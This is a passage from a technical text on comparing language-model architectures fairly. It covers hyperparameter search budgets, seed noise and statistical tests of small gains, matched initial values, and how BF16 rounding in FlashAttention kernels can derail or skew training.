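| 100 | 2.51 | 65.0 |

A team that tries 100 settings for its own design and 10 for the baseline can expect to report a 1.9-point gain even if the two designs are equally good. If it trains the baseline only once, with settings from an old paper that are no better than average, the expected gain rises to 5 points. These figures assume that scores are normally distributed. Real scores rarely are, since many settings fail badly and the good ones bunch together near a ceiling, so the advantage of extra trials may level off sooner.

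Part of the best score is luck, which disappears when the tester trains the model again. If the spread of 2 points combines a standard deviation of 1.6 from the settings with 1.2 from the seeds (1.6² + 1.2² = 2²), then 1.6²/2² = 64% of the improvement lasts. On retraining, the best of 100 trials would average 63.2 instead of 65.0, and the best of 10 would average 62.0. Retraining removes the luck but leaves a gap of 1.2 points, which only an equal search would remove. Melis and colleagues saw a mild version of this luck when their best validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average from retraining the same settings.

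Small differences in tuning matter less, but they still affect the comparison. Allen-Zhu searched a wide range of learning rates, then trained each transformer at its best two and, at the smaller sizes, each recurrent design at its best three. The summary tables give the best score on each task, and the best of three draws is on average 0.28 standard deviations higher than the best of two. Allen-Zhu points out that this favours the recurrent designs, which makes their poor results at retrieving information from a text more convincing.

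### How many trials a stable ranking needs

The largest body of evidence on search budgets comes from policy learning, in which a program learns from recorded examples how to control a robot or play a game. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) trained 162,864 models with ten methods on 114 data sets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. It ran up to about 200 trials for each pair of method and data set, then checked how few trials would have given the same answer.

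For tasks with continuous movements, such as controlling a robot arm, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the methods took longer to settle. For Atari games, where the player picks from a few buttons, the ranking was mostly settled after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. A team that stops searching once scores level off may therefore have good models but rank the methods incorrectly.

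Tuning changed how the methods ranked compared with using the settings that earlier papers recommended. IQL, for instance, overtook BCQ. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded examples, had often ranked near the bottom of earlier tables but rose to about the middle on the movement tasks.

The study also found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the pairs. Among the best quarter of settings, the two varied about equally. This suggests spending the budget on searching settings first, then running repeated seeds only for the best ones.

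These numbers are only a rough guide for language models. The study compared learning methods more than architectures, and its models took so little compute that they could be trained hundreds of times. It also judged shorter searches against the ranking from the full search, so agreement was bound to rise with search length, whether or not that ranking was right.

A study can equalize searches by time instead of number of trials, but no method is perfect. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical tables, gave every model the same number of hours, so slow models tried fewer settings, and some lost time to failed runs. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) avoided choosing a single budget by testing 100 settings for each of four optimizers and calculating the expected best result for every budget from 1 to 100 trials. The optimizers' ranking depended on the budget, because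 some had a few excellent settings that a short search would probably miss. An architecture study could use its existing tuning runs to plot expected best result against budget in the same way.

### Which approach to use, and what to report

The meaning of a result under a shared recipe depends on which architecture the recipe was tuned for. If a new design beats the baseline using the baseline's settings, the gain is probably real, because those settings likely put the new design at a disadvantage. If it loses, the settings may be the reason. When both models use the new design's settings, a win is weak evidence for the design, while a loss is serious evidence against it.

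A shared recipe is therefore a sensible way to screen many small changes, or to test a claim that a new part works without retuning. It is safer if the tester also tries a higher and a lower learning rate for each design. If both designs do best at the shared learning rate, as they did in Schwethelm and colleagues' study of looped models, there is little reason to tune it further. Separate tuning is worth the extra runs when the designs learn in different ways, as attention and recurrent memory do, or when the tester is about to report that a claimed gain doesn't exist.

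Separate tuning doesn't have to mean hundreds of full runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares older and newer language models, tried eight learning rates at each of 11 small sizes and gave each trial 5% of the usual number of tokens. Eight such trials cost 40% of one full run. For each size, the study fitted a parabola to the losses,

L = a(ln η)² + b(ln η) + c

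where η is the learning rate, and took the lowest point, ln η = −b/(2a), as the best rate. It then fitted a separate curve for each architecture to predict the best rate for larger models. The weak point is the short trials. Wen and colleagues found that the best learning rate shifted with model size or token budget for every optimizer whose settings they tracked, so at least one longer run should check the prediction.

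Good settings from earlier projects can also help. Omi and colleagues took the best tenth of trials from other tasks and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. On tasks outside that pool, the new defaults scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.47 for a software library's defaults and 0.93 after a full search. They gave half the benefit of tuning without any trials on the new task. A new architecture, however, may have no earlier trials to draw on.

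*Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a small search clearly enough for others to judge it. The study tested both architectures on the same coarse grid of four learning rates, with three seeds at each rate. It picked the rate with the lowest average error for each architecture, listed the chosen rates, and then retrained the models from scratch on newly generated data.

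A report on a search should include:

- the hyperparameters searched for each design, with the range or list of values
- how the search picked each new setting, whether from a grid, at random or with a program such as Vizier
- the number of trials and the compute spent on each design, counting failed runs and any tuning done while developing it
- the rule for choosing the winner and the data behind it, which must not be the test data (choosing on test data changed the ranks of 18 of 40 models in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026))
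- the winning values, and whether any of them lies at the edge of its range, where a wider search might have found something better
- the score at every learning rate tried, including the bad ones
- whether the final scores come from the search itself or from fresh runs with new seeds
- the settings that each run actually used, taken from its saved records

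## Measuring seed noise and testing the difference

Scores almost always differ between two designs, even carefully tuned ones, and between two runs of the same design. The noise floor is the spread of scores a tester gets by retraining one model and changing only the seed. A new design's lead means little until the tester has compared it with that spread.

### Where the randomness enters

The seed determines the starting values of the parameters (initialization) and the order of the training text. Some designs, such as the adaptive CoTFormer, also need random numbers during training. Each update starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so a small early difference can grow until two runs end in noticeably different models.

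In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) separately measured the two main sources of seed noise, initialization and data order. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the validation loss was 0.0082 when both sources varied, 0.0076 when only initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only data order varied.

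If the two sources simply added up, changing both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105, because variances (the squares of standard deviations) add. The measured 0.0082 is lower, which suggests that either source alone produces most of the variation. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work with the same finding, in which even a small disturbance was enough. Their own runs can't settle this, because the 95% interval for a standard deviation from five runs extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Still, fixing the data order probably won't remove much of the noise.

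Noise in the loss also affects anything calculated from it. The same team fitted a curve to losses at several model sizes to predict the lowest loss a model of unlimited size could reach, and the prediction varied by up to 0.02 across three seeds.

Benchmark scores can vary enough between seeds to hide architectural gains, as they did in the earlier, 1.3-billion-parameter study of Canon layers. Allen-Zhu trained the same plain transformer with eight seeds for that study. Accuracy varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, by up to 3 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and by 1 to 3 on most other multiple-choice tests. Scores varied more on tasks that require the model to write out an answer, by 9 points on one and 8 on another. Substantial variation remained when the data order was fixed and only the initialization changed. The gap between the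 best and worst of eight normally distributed scores averages 2.85 standard deviations, so a 4-point gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

Averaging over many benchmarks reduces seed noise. If twelve benchmarks each had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across seeds and varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would be 0.7/√12 ≈ 0.2 points.

Allen-Zhu instead used artificial tasks, such as following a chain of links through a list, which can show much larger differences between designs than ordinary benchmarks do. On these tasks, Canon layers let a transformer follow two to four times as many steps. However, a large gain on an artificial task may be small or absent on ordinary text.

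### Nineteen changes and one recipe

In their 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues at Tencent measured a noise floor before judging any architecture. Their baseline was a Llama-style transformer with 24 layers and 1.2 billion parameters. Every run used the same recipe and about 23 billion tokens, and training FLOPs per step stayed within 0.13% of the baseline's. The score was the average accuracy on twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, LAMBADA and BoolQ.

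The paper's "20 modifications" include the unmodified baseline, so the team tested 19 changes. Four of these contain QK-Norm, alone or in combination. The team picked the changes to cover attention, feed-forward layers, normalization and residual connections, so the share that failed doesn't estimate how often published changes fail in general.

Zhao and colleagues ran the baseline, QK-Norm and Softpick with three seeds each, and the other 17 changes once each. The baseline runs scored 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853, with a mean of 0.4829 and a standard deviation of 0.0021. The standard deviations for QK-Norm and Softpick were 0.0015 and 0.0013. For every comparison, they used the baseline's standard deviation, the largest of the three. The paper says in its main text that the seeds also changed the data order, but in an appendix that the order stayed fixed. Judging by the runs of Kim and colleagues,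 this probably makes little difference.

A z-score expresses each difference in units of this noise:

z = (x − m) / s

The z-score is (x − m)/s, where x is the new design's score and m and s are the baseline's mean and standard deviation. If m and s were exact and the noise were normally distributed, a change with no effect would have a z-score above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time. With these thresholds, six changes improved the score, six lowered it and seven were within the noise.

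If none of the changes had an effect and the 19 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change has no effect. The Bonferroni correction compensates for the false alarms by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, so a result counts as significant only if its original p-value is below 0.05/19 = 0.0026. Two gains and five losses met this threshold.

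Other corrections gave similar results. The Holm method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18, and so on, kept the same seven changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method accepted three more gains and one more loss. It is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones, rather than the chance of any false finding.

### What changes when the noise itself is uncertain

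These tests treat the baseline's mean and standard deviation as known, although both are estimated from only three runs. For normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs is 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. The true standard deviation could therefore be from 0.0011 to 0.013, and at the upper end even the survey's largest gain, 0.0093, would be less than one standard deviation.

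A t-test takes this uncertainty into account. For one new run against three baseline runs,

t = (x − m) / (s × √(1 + 1/3)) = z / 1.155

The extra 1/3 allows for the error in the baseline's mean. The tester then compares t with a t-distribution that has two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of baseline runs. Extreme values are much more common in this distribution than in a normal one. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value has a simple formula:

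p = 1 − |t| / √(t² + 2)

HybridNorm's z-score of 3.19 becomes t = 2.76 (p = 0.11), and Softpick's z-score of 4.47 becomes t = 3.87 (p = 0.06). Based on single runs, neither gain is significant, even before correcting for the 19 tests. The table applies the same test to all twelve changes with z-scores above 2 or below −2.

| Change | Difference | z | Published p, corrected | p from the t-test | Corrected |
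|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick (sets small attention weights to zero) | +0.0093 | 4.47 | 0.00015 | 0.06 | 1 |
| HybridNorm (moves the normalization in the feed-forward part) | +0.0067 | 3.19 | 0.027 | 0.11 | 1 |
| QK-Norm (normalizes the vectors that attention compares) | +0.0053 | 2.51 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Sandwich Norm (normalizes before and after each part) | +0.0051 | 2.45 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 1 |
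| ReLU² (another feed-forward function) | +0.0049 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Selective Attention (lets tokens be masked out) | +0.0045 | 2.15 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Differential attention (subtracts one attention pattern from another) | −0.0050 | −2.45 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 1 |
| LayerScale (scales each part's output, starting near zero) | −0.0091 | −4.42 | 0.00018 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Hyper-connections (parallel residual streams) | −0.0203 | −9.79 | below 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.26 |
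| Attention residuals (attention over earlier layers) | −0.0611 | −29.47 | below 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.029 |
| SSMax (rescales attention scores by text length) | −0.0621 | −29.94 | below 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.028 |
| Sigmoid attention (weights that need not add up to one) | −0.1612 | −77.68 | below 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |

Only the three largest losses remain significant in the t-test after the correction. These versions failed under this recipe, but the test does not show whether each was faithful to its original.

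The t-test is conservative because it estimates seed noise from only the three baseline runs, although the survey repeated three designs. If all designs vary equally, a tester can pool the three standard deviations into one estimate, √((0.0021² + 0.0015² + 0.0013²)/3) = 0.0017, with six degrees of freedom. The loss from hyper-connections is then also significant after correction, with a p-value of 0.0008, and LayerScale narrowly misses significance at 0.056. HybridNorm's p-value is 0.013 before correction and 0.25 after it, so its gain remains unconfirmed under either noise estimate. Its training also broke down in the survey's 3-billion-parameter runs.

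The survey also used a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing scores with replacement and recalculates the mean each time. Zhao and colleagues drew 10,000 samples and never found Softpick's mean at or below the baseline's. But three scores allow only ten different combinations, and a resampled mean cannot fall outside the range of the original scores. Softpick's worst run beat the baseline's best, so the bootstrap could not have produced any other result.

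Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds make bootstrap intervals too narrow, and that some borderline results could change with more runs. They describe the corrections for multiple tests as a conservative substitute for those runs. But these corrections account only for the number of tests, and multiplying a p-value by 19 doesn't help if it was computed from a poor estimate of the noise.

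The seven changes within the noise may still be useful. One of them, Softmax-Cap, limits extreme attention scores, but the limit almost never takes effect with texts of 1,024 tokens. This run was therefore practically a fourth baseline run, yet it scored 0.4854, higher than all three actual baseline runs. A study that compared it only with the baseline run that scored 0.4815 would have wrongly credited the change with a gain of 0.0039.

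### Softpick's own three seeds

Softpick has better evidence than its single-run z-score. Its three runs scored 0.4922, 0.4905 and 0.4931. Welch's t-test compares two sets of runs without assuming that they have the same spread:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The test uses each design's mean m, standard deviation s and number of runs n. It also estimates the degrees of freedom from the two standard deviations, which gives about 3.4 here. For Softpick, t is 6.36 and the p-value is 0.0053, with an average gain of 0.009 (95% interval roughly 0.005 to 0.013). For QK-Norm, t is 4.39 and the p-value is 0.015.

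These p-values probably need correcting for the number of methods tested. Zhao and colleagues argue that they don't, because each test concerns one method, however many others the survey covered. That would be right if they had picked the two methods in advance. But they describe QK-Norm and Softpick as the strongest changes of their respective kinds, so they presumably chose them after seeing the first results. The first run is then used both to choose the method and to test it. With the full correction for 19 tests, Softpick's p-value rises to 0.10.

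A fairer check leaves out Softpick's first run, since that run led to the choice. If the first result had been luck, the other two runs should have scored closer to the baseline. They averaged 0.4918, which is 0.0089 above the baseline and close to the first run's gain of 0.0093. A t-test comparing these two runs with the three baseline runs, assuming equal variances, gives a p-value of about 0.016. Softpick's gain is therefore probably real under this recipe, though it is less than one percentage point.

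### How many seeds a test needs

The number of seeds depends on the noise and on the smallest gain worth finding. For two designs with n runs each,

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the true gain. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With σ = 0.0021, the formula gives 2.8 runs for a gain of 0.005 and 17.3 for a gain of 0.002. Both numbers are slightly too low because the tester has to estimate σ from the runs. The table allows for this.

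| True gain | Seeds per design, one planned test | Seeds per design, 19 tests with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.002 | 19 | 35 |

With three seeds per design, a tester would detect a true gain of 0.005 only about 60% of the time. Most groups could not run enough seeds to detect a gain of 0.002. One run in the Tencent survey took about 16 hours on eight accelerators, so running 19 seeds for each of two designs would take the same machine 25 days. Testing all 19 changes and the baseline with 35 seeds each would take 700 runs, compared with 26 in the published survey. If the true noise were twice the estimate, the number of seeds needed would roughly quadruple in each case.

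When a survey compares many designs with one baseline, extra runs are most useful on the baseline, because every comparison uses them. If Zhao and colleagues had trained ten baseline models, seven more than they did, and found the same mean and spread, a single run with a z-score of 4.47 would have had a p-value of 0.002, or 0.04 after correction, and would have passed. The new designs would still have had only one run each, so the test would have been reliable only if their results varied about as much as the baseline's.

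### The Three-Phase Transformer and seed 42

Running more seeds can reverse a result as well as weaken it. *Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) describes a design that divides each token's vector into N equal parts, normalizes the parts separately and rotates them by evenly spaced angles. The standard version has three parts, by analogy with three-phase electric power.

Abu Ayyash tested whether three parts are better than one by training both versions with 123 million parameters on Wikipedia text, and the result depended on the seed. With seed 42, the three-part version had the lower perplexity at all 30 evaluations during training and finished at 16.06, against 16.17 for the one-part version. The one-part version had won in models with 5.5 million parameters. The reversal could plausibly be explained by the three parts sharing their rotation angles, which might limit overfitting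 in larger models. Two more seeds then gave the opposite result at 123 million parameters.

| Seed | Three parts | One part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.24 | 16.11 | +0.13 |
| 42 | 16.06 | 16.17 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 16.21 | 16.01 | +0.21 |

The average difference is 0.08 in favour of one part, with a standard error of 0.09, so the runs don't show that either version is better. The 30 evaluations in a row are weaker evidence than they looked, because they all came from the same pair of runs. A run that gets a better start can stay ahead throughout, so evaluating it more often adds little evidence.

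Seed 42 is a popular default, but its results here ranked at both extremes. At 123 million parameters, it gave the best of three results for the three-part version and the worst of three for the one-part version. At 5.5 million, it gave the worst of five for the three-part version. A seed that gives good results for one design may therefore give poor results for another, or for the same design at another size.

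The main claim, that the design beats a conventional transformer, is better supported. That comparison also used seed 42, and perplexity fell from 17.31 to 16.06, or 7.2%. Using the average of the new design's three seeds instead of the best one, the improvement is 6.6%. The conventional transformer had only one run, so its seed noise is unknown. Abu Ayyash assumes it varies about as much as the new design and estimates the gain at roughly nine times the noise. A t-test of the single run against the three gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is less striking but still good evidence of a difference.

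### Paired seeds and copied starting values

Testers often give both designs the same seeds and analyse the difference within each pair, as in the table above. The aim is to cancel whatever luck the two runs share. The standard deviation of the differences is

s_d = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r × s₁ × s₂)

where r is the correlation between the two designs' scores across seeds. Pairing reduces the noise only if r is positive, meaning that seeds which help one design tend to help the other.

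Pairing runs by seed seems to have reduced the noise in the Tencent paper's comparison and increased it in the Three-Phase experiment. If the Tencent paper lists its runs in seed order, Softpick led the baseline by 0.0102, 0.0090 and 0.0078. These leads have a standard deviation of 0.0012, about half the 0.0025 expected from unrelated runs. In the Three-Phase experiment, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.16, more than the 0.12 expected from unrelated runs. Either pattern could be chance, because three pairs are too few to estimate a correlation.

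Pairing can also fail because the same seed doesn't guarantee the same starting values. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the program takes numbers from it in the order it builds the model. Suppose a model has parts A, B and C, built in that order, and each needs 100 numbers. Part C then gets numbers 201 to 300. If a tester removes part B, part C gets numbers 101 to 200 instead and starts from different values, although nobody changed it.

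In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, an apparent interaction between architecture and data vanished once the researchers copied the models' starting values so that they matched. Removing part of attention had seemed to reduce the advantage of training on compact rewordings of a text over repeating the text itself, but 53 of the 140 shared parameter arrays had started from different values.

A mismatch of this kind adds ordinary seed noise to a comparison that seems to have none, without favouring either design in advance. The apparent effect was probably one draw of that noise. Averaging over many seeds would also have removed it, but would have taken much more compute.

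The tester can fix this with a few lines of code that build both models, copy the values of parameter arrays with the same name and shape from one model to the other, and check that they match before the first update. The tester repeats this with new starting values for each additional pair. Separate random generators for initialization and data order also help, because a change in one then can't affect the other. The main models in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* used separate seeds for initialization and training.

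Parameters that exist in only one design can't be copied and still need random values, and values that suit one architecture may suit another less well. The designs also compute different outputs from the first step, so their parameters soon diverge even from an identical start. In Kim and colleagues' runs, using the same data order every time reduced the variance of the loss by only about 14%. Matched starts and data orders are worth using because they take almost no extra effort, but they can't replace repeated runs with different seeds.

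## Attention software, number formats and hardware

Two training runs with the same architecture, data, hyperparameters and seed can still produce different models, because programs that implement the same formula can round numbers differently. The effect is usually no larger than the difference between runs with different seeds. In a few documented cases, however, rounding errors in the attention code ruined a run, and a tester who missed the cause could easily have blamed the architecture.

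### Rounding and BF16

Computers store most numbers in a binary version of scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent for the scale and a fraction for the digits. The FP32 format uses 32 bits per number, 23 of them for the fraction. Most language models now train largely in BF16, which uses 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. BF16 covers the same range as FP32 but keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart just above 1, and 2 apart just above 256. The computer rounds any result between two neighbours to the nearer one. If the result is exactly halfway, it picks the one whose last bit is zero.

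Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change a sum. In BF16, with rounding after each step:

(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

In the first line, 257 is halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds down to 256 both times. Training code reduces such errors by adding in FP32 and rounding to BF16 only when it stores a result, but FP32 sums also depend on the order of addition.

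A GPU splits a long sum among many processors, and the split depends on the software and the hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that different GPU models use different programs to multiply matrices, so the same language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The software that GPUs use to exchange results can also change the order of addition, as may have happened in the CoTFormer rerun.

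### How FlashAttention works

Attention gives each token a query, a key and a value vector. Multiplying one token's query with the keys of other tokens gives the scores s₁, s₂ and so on. The output is an average of the value vectors, weighted by the exponentials of the scores:

output = Σ e^(s_j) v_j / Σ e^(s_j)

A straightforward program, usually called standard attention, stores the score for every pair of tokens. A text of 4,096 tokens has about 17 million such pairs, and each layer computes them many times over in parallel units called heads. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, avoids storing this table. It is a kernel, a program for one operation on a GPU, and it works through the keys and values in blocks:

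1. It loads a block into the GPU's small, fast memory and computes the scores for that block.
2. It updates a running maximum m, the largest score so far. Subtracting m from every score keeps the exponentials from becoming too large and doesn't change the average.
3. It updates a running sum ℓ of the exponentials and a running weighted sum o of the values. If the maximum has risen from m to m′, it first multiplies both by e^(m − m′).
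4. After the last block, it divides o by ℓ.

Suppose two blocks hold one token each, with scores 1 and 3 and values 10 and 20. After the first block, m = 1, ℓ = 1 and o = 10. The second block raises the maximum to 3, so the kernel multiplies ℓ and o by e^(−2) ≈ 0.135, then adds 1 to ℓ and 20 to o for the new token. Now ℓ ≈ 1.135 and o ≈ 21.35, so the output is 21.35/1.135 ≈ 18.8, which matches the result of the formula above.

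The backward pass needs the attention weights again. FlashAttention recomputes them block by block from the queries, the keys and one saved number per token, m + log ℓ. It then calculates the gradient of the scores:

dS = P ∘ (dP − δ), where δ = rowsum(dO ∘ O)

P holds the attention weights and O the outputs, and dP and dO are their gradients. To get δ for a token, the kernel multiplies the token's output by its gradient entry by entry (written ∘) and adds up the products. This shortcut saves work, but any rounding error in the stored output O carries over into δ and then into the gradients for the queries and keys.

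### An early measurement

Golden, Hsia and colleagues (2024), in *Is Flash Attention Stable?*, measured how much FlashAttention differs from standard attention. They wrote their own version of the algorithm so they could change the number format at each step, and fed it random vectors. In a single forward pass in BF16, FlashAttention's largest error, measured against a 64-bit calculation, was about ten times that of standard attention. The gap grew with longer sequences and shrank with larger blocks, which need less rescaling.

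To test whether this matters in training, they trained a text-to-image model with each kind of attention and measured how far the weights drifted apart. The drift was 2 to 5 times smaller than between training in FP16 (another 16-bit format) and in FP32, and no larger than between two random initializations.

These results suggest that FlashAttention is normally harmless, but they can't rule out failures. Golden and colleagues did not compare the quality of the finished models, and the distance between two models' weights can't show whether one model is worse. Random vectors also lack the patterns that develop in a model during training, and later work found that serious errors depend on such patterns.

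### The GPT-2 loss explosion

For more than two years, users of nanoGPT, a popular program for training small GPT-2 models, had reported that the loss sometimes exploded when they trained with FlashAttention in BF16. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure in a 12-layer model. They then changed one part of the attention code at a time, replaying the same batches in the same order for each test.

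| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence processed as one block | fails |
| FlashAttention in layer 2 only | fails |
| Standard attention in layer 2, FlashAttention elsewhere | stable |
| δ calculated as rowsum(dP ∘ P), without the stored output | stable |
| O calculated in FP32, everything else unchanged | stable |
| O calculated in FP32 for six of the 12 heads | stable |
| Only the weighted sum of values calculated in FP32 | stable |

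The first row shows that the division into blocks did not cause the failure. The next two rows show that the failure came from one layer, and the rest show that the cause was rounding in the output O, which affects the gradients through δ. To save time, Qiu and Yao identified failing runs by an early warning sign in the weights.

The rounding errors did not cancel out as they usually do. The kernel subtracts the largest score, so the top token has a weight of e⁰ = 1 before the final division. If two tokens tie for the top score, both have a weight of 1, and the kernel adds their values without scaling them down. In the affected parts of the vectors, most values were negative. The sum of two such BF16 numbers often needs one more bit than BF16 has, which would put it halfway between two BF16 numbers. Small contributions from other tokens move the sum just past halfway, so it rounds to the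 more negative number. In one case the exact sum was −4.70399 and the stored result was −4.71875.

The output was therefore slightly too negative. Its gradient was negative in the same places, so δ was too large. The resulting errors in the weight updates pointed in a similar direction across tokens and training steps and built up until training collapsed.

Subtracting the same number from all of a token's scores leaves the final weights unchanged, so the fix can safely change that number. When the top score is tied, the modified kernel subtracts twice that score if it is positive and nothing if it is negative, so that no weight equals 1 before the division. With this change, the small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without failing, and a medium-sized one for 100,000. This is strong evidence that biased rounding caused the explosion, though only for GPT-2 models in BF16.

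### A quieter failure in FlashAttention-3

Numerical errors can also damage a model without making training diverge. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, changing only the attention code between runs and keeping the seed and data order the same.

| Attention code | Final training loss | Tokens before the gradient norm passed 10 |
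|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1.665 | never |
| FlashAttention-3 | 1.866 | 29.9 billion |
| FlashAttention-3, average key subtracted first | 1.903 | 33.2 billion |
| FlashAttention-3, forward pass repaired | 1.679 | never |
| FlashAttention-3, both passes repaired | 1.665 | never |

The gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradients, stayed below 1 after the start of the healthy runs. With FlashAttention-3, training looked normal for 25 billion tokens. The gradients then grew about a thousandfold and the loss ended 0.2 higher than with FP32 attention, but the program never produced an invalid number or an error message.

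Chen and colleagues found two causes. The first, which resembles the GPT-2 failure, is that the kernel scales the scores and subtracts the maximum in one step to save an instruction. This leaves a small error in the stored output and therefore in δ. The second is that the kernel rounds dS to BF16. Each row of dS should sum to zero, so that shifting all the keys by the same amount has no effect. For example, if a row is 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0, BF16 rounds the first entry to 1, and the row then sums to −3/1024. If all four keys have 65,536 as their first coordinate, the first coordinate of the query gradient is −24 instead of 0 after the usual scaling by 1/8.

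Repairing only the forward pass made training look stable, but the final loss was still 0.014 higher than with FP32. Typical attention scores in the two worst layers were in the tens of thousands, compared with less than 10 in the accurate runs. Each version was run with one seed, so the 0.014 is much less certain than the 0.2. If it is real, it matters for architecture tests, because gains are often that small. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, for example, QK-Norm lowered validation loss by 0.012.

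The run with Qiu and Yao's released code did worst. Its loss stalled at about 2.3, and Chen and colleagues stopped it after 13 billion tokens. Subtracting twice the top score, a numerical fix that works for another model, made the exponentials too small for the kernel to represent properly.

### What this means for architecture tests

Neither study set out to compare architectures, so any implications for such comparisons are inferred. The most direct is that two models may differ in numerical error as well as in architecture. This could happen if a new attention design has no fast kernel, because its developers might run it on plain code while the baseline uses FlashAttention. The French comparison had a similar mismatch, since ModernBERT used FlashAttention and DeBERTaV3 didn't. It is unknown whether this affected the scores.

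Attention kernels can differ greatly in numerical error. On inputs from the two worst layers of the failing run, Chen and colleagues measured a typical query-gradient error of 7.7 times the size of the correct gradient for FlashAttention-2 and -3. The error was about 2.2 times for the fast kernels in PyTorch and Nvidia's cuDNN library, and only 0.4% for PyTorch's plain BF16 code. On inputs from the healthy runs, FlashAttention-3 and cuDNN had nearly the same error, so the choice between those two probably matters little until a run starts to fail.

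A second inference is that a design that stabilizes training might beat a baseline only because the baseline failed numerically. Qiu and Yao suggest that QK-Norm and gated attention work by preventing rounding errors from accumulating in the same direction, but they did not test this. If they are right, part of the gain from these designs would disappear with a more accurate kernel. That part would still be useful to anyone who trains with the flawed kernel, but it would not show that the design learns better. Chance can also decide which model fails. Qiu and Yao cite a study in which about 10% of GPT-2 runs diverged in pure BF16 and none did in TF32, which has three more bits for the fraction.

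A new design can also do worse in a comparison for numerical reasons. The model that failed with FlashAttention-3 used attention residuals, which let each layer draw on the outputs of all earlier layers. A tester who compared it with an ordinary transformer might have blamed the design for the extra 0.2 of loss. Chen and colleagues also checked ordinary transformers, and the gradient error stayed below 1% at the normal learning rate. But those models had only 102 million parameters and trained on about 0.26 billion tokens, so it is unclear whether the design, the size or the length of training explains the difference.

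Attention residuals also did badly in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, but this numerical problem is unlikely to be the main reason. After 23 billion tokens, the validation loss of their model with attention residuals was 0.33 higher than the baseline's. After the same number of tokens in the other study, FlashAttention-3 had raised the loss by only about 0.01.

### The same baseline on different hardware

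Zhao and colleagues provide some reassurance. They ran their survey on accelerators from an unnamed vendor, then retrained the baseline on Nvidia A100 GPUs with the same model code, recipe and data order but different low-level kernels. The average accuracy was 0.4820 on the first system and 0.4821 on the second. Individual tasks changed more, with BoolQ rising by 0.029 and WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, falling by 0.021. (The paper's text gives 0.025 as the limit for single tasks, but its table shows the larger figure for BoolQ.)

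The close match in the average is partly luck. Given the noise floor of 0.0021, the difference between two runs with different seeds has a standard deviation of about 0.003, and only a few percent of pairs would agree this closely. A new seed alone could produce the changes on single tasks, since BoolQ varied by up to 3 points in Allen-Zhu's eight runs. Validation loss differed by 0.015 between the two systems, slightly more than the gain from QK-Norm, but the seed noise in that loss is unknown.

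Changing the hardware therefore had no clear effect on this baseline's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues did not retrain any modified design on the A100s, though designs with unusual attention code are the most likely to depend on the kernel. The paper lists 32 attention heads for the main model but 16 for the A100 run, which is either an error or a difference in architecture.

### Deterministic training

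Even one kernel on one machine can give different results from run to run. In FlashAttention's backward pass, many processors add their contributions to the same query gradients, normally in whatever order they finish. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated identical backward passes ten times and found that gradient values differed by up to 0.0002 to 0.0005 on average. FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode removes these differences by fixing the order, but it makes the backward pass up to 37.9% slower. Better scheduling made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

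*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) makes the order of addition irrelevant instead. Its kernel rounds every contribution to a whole number on a common scale, and sums of whole numbers are exact as long as they don't overflow. On an H100 GPU, its deterministic backward pass was 1.05 times as fast as the fastest ordinary one. DeepSeek-V4's training software is also deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

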